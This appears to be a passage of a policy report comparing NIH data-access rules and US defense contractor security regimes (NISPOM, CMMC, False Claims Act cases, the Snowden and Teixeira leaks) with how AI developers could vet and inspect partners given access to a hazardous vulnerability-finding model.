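### The American security standard

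The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds large collections of genetic and health data that it releases only to approved users. Since January 25, 2025, new and renewed agreements have required these users to protect the data under NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard. NIH normally approves access for a year at a time, so the rule should by now cover nearly all active users.

NIST SP 800-171 has 110 controls in 14 groups, and meeting them is "time consuming and expensive", according to *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025), Washington University in St. Louis's guide for its researchers. Both the researcher and the institution must attest that they comply and, if they use a cloud company, that its systems do too. NIH (2024) holds its own repositories to a related standard, NIST SP 800-53.

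COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) reports that NIH refused to delay the requirement's start date but allowed institutions to deviate from some controls. An institution that doesn't yet comply can also attest if it has a written plan for fixing the gaps, according to the University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025). Misleading statements can lead to sanctions. This is a reasonable way to introduce an expensive standard, but an attestation may describe security that an institution has planned and not yet put in place.

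AI developers could use the standard instead of writing their own lists of attestations. Many partners may already know it, because universities with Defense Department and NASA contracts have had to comply since 2018, according to CASC (2025), a coalition of academic computing centers. The standard would help secure a partner's laptops and networks, but it does not replace an output check because it wouldn't stop an approved user from exporting something harmful.

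The United States also limits access by country. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in "countries of concern", including China and Russia, from its controlled-access repositories. According to a WashU notice, a Justice Department rule that took effect on April 8, 2025, restricts those countries' access to Americans' bulk sensitive data even outside NIH. Human genetic data counts as "bulk" if it covers more than 100 people.

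A similar ban at UK Biobank would have kept out all the hospitals in the table. It would also have excluded many honest Chinese researchers, perhaps including the one who reported the first listing.

### What would work for a hazardous model

#### Approving a project

Approving access by project would give each approval a specific purpose and an end date, which current programs mostly lack. For example, a bank could get 12 months for a named team to test its payment software, and it would need an amendment before testing the systems of a lender it had bought.

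The institution's signature is useful because it puts the whole institution's access at risk. When UK Biobank banned Second Xiangya Hospital, colleagues on unrelated projects lost their access too. That risk gives everyone at an institution a reason to object when someone lends a login, but it also gives the institution a reason to hide a leak.

A publication duty would need to change, because a red team shouldn't publish an exploit for an unpatched flaw. A developer could instead require the team to report each confirmed flaw to whoever maintains the software, with a deadline.

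UK Biobank compares the names on each paper with the researchers registered on the project, and asks the institution to explain any differences. A developer could do the same with the names credited in public vulnerability reports. An unregistered name might belong to a colleague who only wrote the patch, but it would be worth asking about.

#### Where an independent panel fits

A panel that takes 30 days to decide would be far too slow for Defense Access, but it would suit Specialized Access and appeals from refused applicants. It would need different members from a panel that reviews requests for clinical trial data, because scientific merit is a poor predictor of whether a team can keep an exploit from leaking.

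A hospital in the middle of a ransomware attack can't wait for a panel's approval. It should get approval beforehand for an incident-response project that covers its own systems and names the outside firm it would call. It could then start work immediately during an attack, and the panel could review any emergency additions afterwards.

#### Checking what leaves

People who check medical results can follow fairly mechanical rules. Suppose a table shows that 47 patients at four hospitals had a side effect, lists 20, 15 and 10 for three of the hospitals, and hides the fourth number because it is small. Anyone can work out by subtraction that the hidden number is 2. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to leave hidden numbers out of the total or to round small counts.

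An exploit can't be rounded like a figure in trial data. The nearest equivalent is a harmless version, which might open the calculator on the target machine to prove that the attack works. This prevents accidents, but a skilled attacker can replace the harmless part with a harmful one.

UK Biobank's genome data are also hard to remove unnoticed because they run to petabytes. But a short exploit or a laboratory protocol may fit on one screen, and a tester can photograph it without exporting a file.

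UK Biobank estimated that checking exports by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system, which it expects to finish in the first half of 2027. Checking everything a model writes would take far more staff. If each of a partner's 75 testers ran an agent that produced 200 answers a day, and each answer took ten minutes to check, the partner would need more than 300 full-time checkers.

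A closed workspace makes checking manageable because checkers only have to read what leaves it. If each of the 75 testers exported one report a week and each report took an hour to check, two people could do the work. The bank would need to put a copy of its payment software inside the workspace for testers to run exploits on. That may be practical for a bank, but a grid operator can't easily copy a whole power grid.

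When an exploit has to leave, the checker should look mainly at its destination. A working exploit is a legitimate result of a red team's project, so the checker learns little from finding one in a file. Sending it to the company that maintains the flawed software is normally fine, but a tester's personal email account is a reason to stop the export and call the bank.

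## How governments control contractors who handle classified information

The US government needs private companies to build weapons and run secret networks, so it has to show them classified information, whose disclosure could damage national security. The companies handle this information in their own offices with their own staff, much as a bank does when it uses a hazardous model. The rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a federal regulation (32 CFR part 117). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees an estimated 90 to 95% of US classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

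### What a company has to do

Suppose a 40-person software company in Ohio wants to write code for a classified radar.

1. Sponsorship: the company can't apply for clearance itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it because the work requires classified information.
2. Facility clearance: despite the name, this is a decision about the company and not the building. The company must exist under US law, have a record of lawful conduct, and appoint cleared officials to run its security. Storing secret documents at its office takes a separate approval.
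3. Foreign ownership: the company declares its foreign interests on a form. If a foreign owner could influence the work, DCSA can demand a remedy. For a small shareholder, a board resolution may be enough. For a controlling one, DCSA may want a proxy agreement, which hands the owner's votes to cleared US citizens.
4. Personnel clearance: the government investigates each employee who needs access, and keeps checking afterwards. The company may not request extra clearances to build up a reserve of cleared staff.
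5. Need-to-know: a clearance only makes someone eligible. Whoever holds a document must also decide that a colleague needs it for the contract, and the colleague must have signed a nondisclosure agreement.
6. Contract security specification: for each classified contract, the agency completes a form, DD 254, that identifies the classified information involved and how to protect it.
7. Insider-threat program: a named official collects warning signs about staff, and all cleared employees take yearly training on how to spot and report them.
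8. Reports: the company must tell DCSA about lost secrets, suspicious contacts, changes of ownership, departures of cleared staff and anything that casts doubt on a cleared employee. Possible espionage also goes to the FBI.
9. Inspection: the company inspects itself every year, and its senior manager certifies the result. DCSA's own reviews are due every 12 or 18 months and may come unannounced.
10. Debriefing: when someone leaves or no longer needs access, the company debriefs them and records it.

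Getting a facility clearance takes an average of 120 to 180 days or more, according to *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck* by ISI, a firm that sells help with the process. DCSA publishes no processing time. It handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*.

The NISPOM defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so an electrician who works alone beside an open classified file has access even without reading it. Trusted-tester programs would benefit from a definition this broad. If a bank built an internal assistant on the model, everyone who could use the assistant would count as having access, not only the service account that connects it to the model.

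### Passing the duties to subcontractors

If the Ohio company hires another firm for part of the classified work, it must first confirm that firm's clearance in a government database or with DCSA. It then adds a security clause and a new contract security specification to the subcontract. If the subcontractor hires another firm, it counts as that firm's prime contractor and has the same duties. The company at the top needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only they will see the classified information.

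The prime contractor and subcontractor must each report evidence that the other can't protect classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) warns the prime contractor if it finds serious problems at the subcontractor. A self-employed consultant counts as an employee of the hiring company and generally can't use classified material away from the company's premises.

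The government itself clears every firm in the contracting chain, so it doesn't rely only on the prime contractor's promises. An AI developer that copied only the flow-down clause, which requires each contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, would know nothing about the subcontractors at the bottom of the chain.

### Defense data that isn't classified

Contractors also handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings of an aircraft part. A standard clause in defense contracts (DFARS 252.204-7012) requires them to protect it with the 110 controls in NIST SP 800-171, which NIH now also expects genetics researchers to use. Contractors must include the same clause in their contracts with subcontractors who handle the data.

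Contractors must report a cyber incident to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering it. An incident includes any action over a network with a "potentially adverse effect" on a system, so a contractor can't wait for proof that data left the system. This is a better trigger than the one in Anthropic's partner agreement, which requires a confirmed incident.

For years the department largely took contractors' word that they had the controls in place. In 2018, *The Washington Post* reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of material, including plans for a submarine-launched missile, from a Navy contractor's unclassified network. The next year, the department's inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently applying the required controls, including multi-factor authentication.

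The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Level 1 covers basic protections, and companies assess themselves. Level 2 covers the 110 controls, and many contracts require an outside assessor. Level 3 covers the most sensitive work, and the government does the assessment.

#### What happens when the attestation is false

The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share. Several recent settlements concerned cybersecurity:

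| Organization | Settlement | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Raytheon, its parent RTX and Nightwing | $8.4 million (May 2025) | An internal system used on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts lacked required controls |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million (March 2025) | It reported a score of 104 out of 110 and left it uncorrected for almost a year after a consultant put the true score at −142 |
| Penn State | $1.25 million (October 2024) | It lacked required controls on 15 contracts and misstated when it would have them |
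| Georgia Tech's research corporation | $875,000 (September 2025) | It reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that didn't exist |

MORSECORP's error was large on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. All four cases began with whistleblower lawsuits. Raytheon's whistleblower, a former director of engineering, received about $1.5 million.

The settlements resolved allegations without a trial, and they include only reported cases, so they don't show how common false scores are. They do show that enforcement is slow. The alleged failures at Raytheon began in 2015 and ended in 2021, four years before the settlement.

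AI developers have a weaker version of this deterrent. The Act wouldn't normally apply to a partner that lies to a developer, because the partner hasn't claimed federal money. Developers could still reward whistleblowers themselves. They already pay outsiders who find flaws in their software, and could also pay a partner's employee who proves that the partner's attestation is false.

#### Why the Pentagon paused outside assessments

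Cybersecurity self-assessments became a condition of many new defense contracts in November 2025. Outside assessments were to follow on November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that phase on July 13, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026).

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, suspended phase two of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements. It blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" in a memo quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reported an estimate of more than $7 billion in costs for small businesses.

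*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were only around 100 assessors in May, when experts wanted thousands. The department's 2024 rule estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment, which is valid for three years. To assess them all every three years, 100 assessors would each have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day.

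For now, defense contracts may require only self-assessments under CMMC. The NIST controls still apply, and the government can still conduct its own evaluations. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, warns that a company's self-assessment score could become "Exhibit A" in a False Claims Act investigation.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause. This is unsurprising, because the responses came from the contractors who would have to pay. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, made the better criticism that CMMC focuses too much on a company's security at a single moment. By late October, the task force reviewing the program had outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with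 CMMC*, 2026).

The department retreated because it couldn't inspect tens of thousands of companies at a price small ones could afford. None of this suggests that self-assessments had become more reliable. A trusted-tester program with a few hundred partners doesn't have that inspection problem.

### Two cleared people who leaked

Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of National Security Agency (NSA) documents in 2013. He had worked at the agency's Hawaii site for two contractors, Dell and then Booz Allen Hamilton. A 2016 House Intelligence Committee review concluded that he had removed 1.5 million documents. It found that he had used his systems administrator privileges to search colleagues' network drives and had misled colleagues to obtain their credentials. The journalist Barton Gellman, who had published some of the documents, disputed several of the committee's other claims.

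Administrators have to keep files available but rarely need to read them, and the NSA's network didn't limit their access accordingly. The committee also reported that Snowden began his mass downloads about two weeks after managers reprimanded him over a workplace dispute. In 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA still hadn't fully carried out its planned limits on privileged access. Contractors' employees follow the host agency's security procedures when they work on government premises, so the NSA was largely responsible for the weak access controls.

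USIS, a private company, carried out Snowden's background reinvestigation in 2011. In 2015, it agreed to give up at least $30 million in payments to settle False Claims Act allegations that it had skipped required quality reviews of its investigations. The settlement didn't establish that Snowden's reinvestigation was among those affected. The case is still a warning for anyone who plans to replace attestations with paid outside assessors, because assessors can also skip required work.

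The contractor rules didn't cover Jack Teixeira because he was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, but he held a top-secret clearance and maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit. He posted classified documents on Discord until his arrest in April 2023 and later received a 15-year prison sentence.

The Air Force inspector general's report, released that December, found that people in his supervisory chain knew of as many as four suspicious incidents. Supervisors had caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and had told him to stop. Some of the people who knew the most deliberately withheld details from security officials. According to the report, the leak would probably have been several months shorter if any of them had reported everything they knew.

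The unit had also made the need-to-know rule less clear by encouraging its technicians to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission. The briefings exposed them to secrets they didn't need for their jobs. On night shifts, nobody supervised the work closely or controlled what people printed. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

The two leakers show that neither a background investigation nor the threat of prison stops everyone, although two cases among roughly four million Americans with clearances don't show that vetting usually fails. Both men looked after computers, and their access let them read far more than that work required.

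A bank that uses a hazardous model could make the same mistake with its account administrators, who may be able to open every tester's stored conversations. It should let administrators add and remove users but not read what those users wrote. The Teixeira case also supports sending serious flags to someone outside the security team, since the people closest to him knew the most and kept it to themselves.

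### What a trusted-tester program could copy

#### Clearing the firm and the person separately

Anthropic vets organizations more closely than the people in them, and a second, lighter check on each named tester would fill that gap. The check on the firm should also cover ownership, because the company details Anthropic asks for don't show who controls the firm. A foreign intelligence service would lie about ownership, but Anthropic would still learn of an ordinary change of owner by asking.

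Sponsorship could help firms that are too new for Red Team Access. An approved bank that wanted to hire such a firm could sponsor it for one project and share responsibility for the work. The NISPOM allows a similar limited clearance for a single contract if the sponsoring agency formally accepts the risk.

Developers could also adopt reciprocity. US agencies generally accept each other's clearances instead of repeating the investigation, and OpenAI could likewise accept parts of Anthropic's review of a bank. This would save honest partners work, though a mistake in one developer's review would then affect both.

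#### A specification for each project

Along with a red team's list of test systems, a short form modeled on DD 254 could state who may use the model and what happens to the exploits afterwards. The rule on exploits matters because Anthropic's commercial terms let a former partner keep its outputs. A defense contractor, by contrast, must normally return government material when the contract ends, although it may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects.

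Need-to-know works less well for the flaws a model finds than for classified information, because someone outside the program often has to learn about a flaw to fix it. A partner should therefore limit who can use the model and read about unpatched flaws, while still allowing reports to reach the software's maintainer.

#### Exits and partial suspensions

When a tester leaves, the partner should tell the developer the same day and hold a short exit interview that covers which exploits, keys and notes the tester still has.

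Short of revoking a company's clearance, DCSA can "invalidate" it, which stops the company from winning new classified work while it fixes the problem. Existing work can continue if the agency that ordered it agrees. A developer could similarly freeze new users and projects while letting a hospital continue its incident response.

#### Inspection compared with attestation

GAO reports that in fiscal year 2025, DCSA spent $163.2 million on industrial security, employed 479 people on it and completed 4,634 reviews. That is roughly $35,000 per review, but inspection itself cost less because the money also covered other work, such as replacing DCSA's data system.

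At that price, a developer could inspect 200 partners once a year for $7 million, which is small compared with the usage credits that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing. If an attack through a partner's account would cause $50 million of harm, an inspection is worth its cost when it lowers the yearly chance of that attack by at least 0.07 percentage points.

An attestation requires almost nothing of the developer, but if it is false, the developer finds out only after something goes wrong, if at all. An inspector could pick five approved testers at random, look at their laptops and ask for the dates of their background checks. According to GAO, one official can review a small company in a day if it keeps no classified material on site. Many partners are similar to such companies because the model's weights stay with the developer, though a partner that stores working exploits needs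 a longer visit.

Inspections also have limits. In fiscal year 2023, DCSA completed 3,618 reviews, although 9,611 sites were due for one. DCSA set up a center to oversee some lower-risk sites remotely, but staff in all 12 of GAO's focus groups complained about it, citing too few people and little reduction in risk. Contractors reported most of the 815 security violations on record in 2025, many of which involved classified information ending up on an unclassified system. Inspections therefore seem to work best when contractors are also required to report violations.

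A developer could visit every partner with Specialized Access and a random sample of those with Red Team Access. For Defense Access, it could rely on enforced login rules instead of visits. Because any Red Team partner could be selected, they would all have a reason to make their attestations true.

#### What doesn't carry over

Full clearances are too slow for trusted-tester programs. A partner that waited 180 days for a facility clearance would lose about half, if not all, of the head start that Anthropic expected in June. The government can grant temporary clearances when early checks find nothing worrying, and a developer would probably have to do something similar for nearly everyone.

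Clearances also depend on powers that a company lacks. Government investigators can search official records, and lying to them is a crime. A developer can buy a commercial background check with the tester's consent, but can't find out whether an intelligence agency has concerns about the tester. Courts have also protected contractors from defamation suits over reports about their own staff that the government requires. A bank that named a suspected employee to OpenAI couldn't count on the same protection.

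The biggest difference is who can take part. A cleared company must be American, and non-citizens can get only limited access, in rare cases where nobody else has the skills. These rules make sense for missile designs, but for a model that finds software flaws, they would exclude a power company in Poland and the volunteers around the world who maintain open-source code, many of whom have no employer to sponsor them.

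Such volunteers could still benefit without using the model themselves. An approved firm could scan their code, confirm each flaw and send them a report with a proposed patch. The volunteers would need no clearance, though they would need time to review the patch.
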